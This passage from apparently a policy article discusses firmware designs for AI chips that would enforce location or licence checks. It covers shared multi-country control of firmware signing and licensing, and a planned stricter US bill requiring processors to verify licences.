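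Repair is harder to allow, but an AI chip could divide its firmware much as OpenTitan does, with the rule in a small locked part and the rest open to the owner. When the rule was no longer needed, the manufacturer could sign a final version without it, as Nvidia did with the mining limit in 2022. The manufacturer would need to promise owners this in advance, because it might no longer exist by then.

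If the chip itself accepted only firmware signed by several countries, no single government could use an update to change the rule or shut down another country's chips. A regulator that issued licences could still withhold them, so the same countries would have to share control of licensing too. Huizenga's text does not require published firmware, independent firmware audits or shared keys. These omissions matter less for a location check than they would for a licence.

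Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027, according to Infobae. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. His party will control the House from January. Unlike the present bill, the new one would have to settle who issues the licences, who can change the firmware that checks them, and how long a lawful owner's chips keep running if the licensing system fails.
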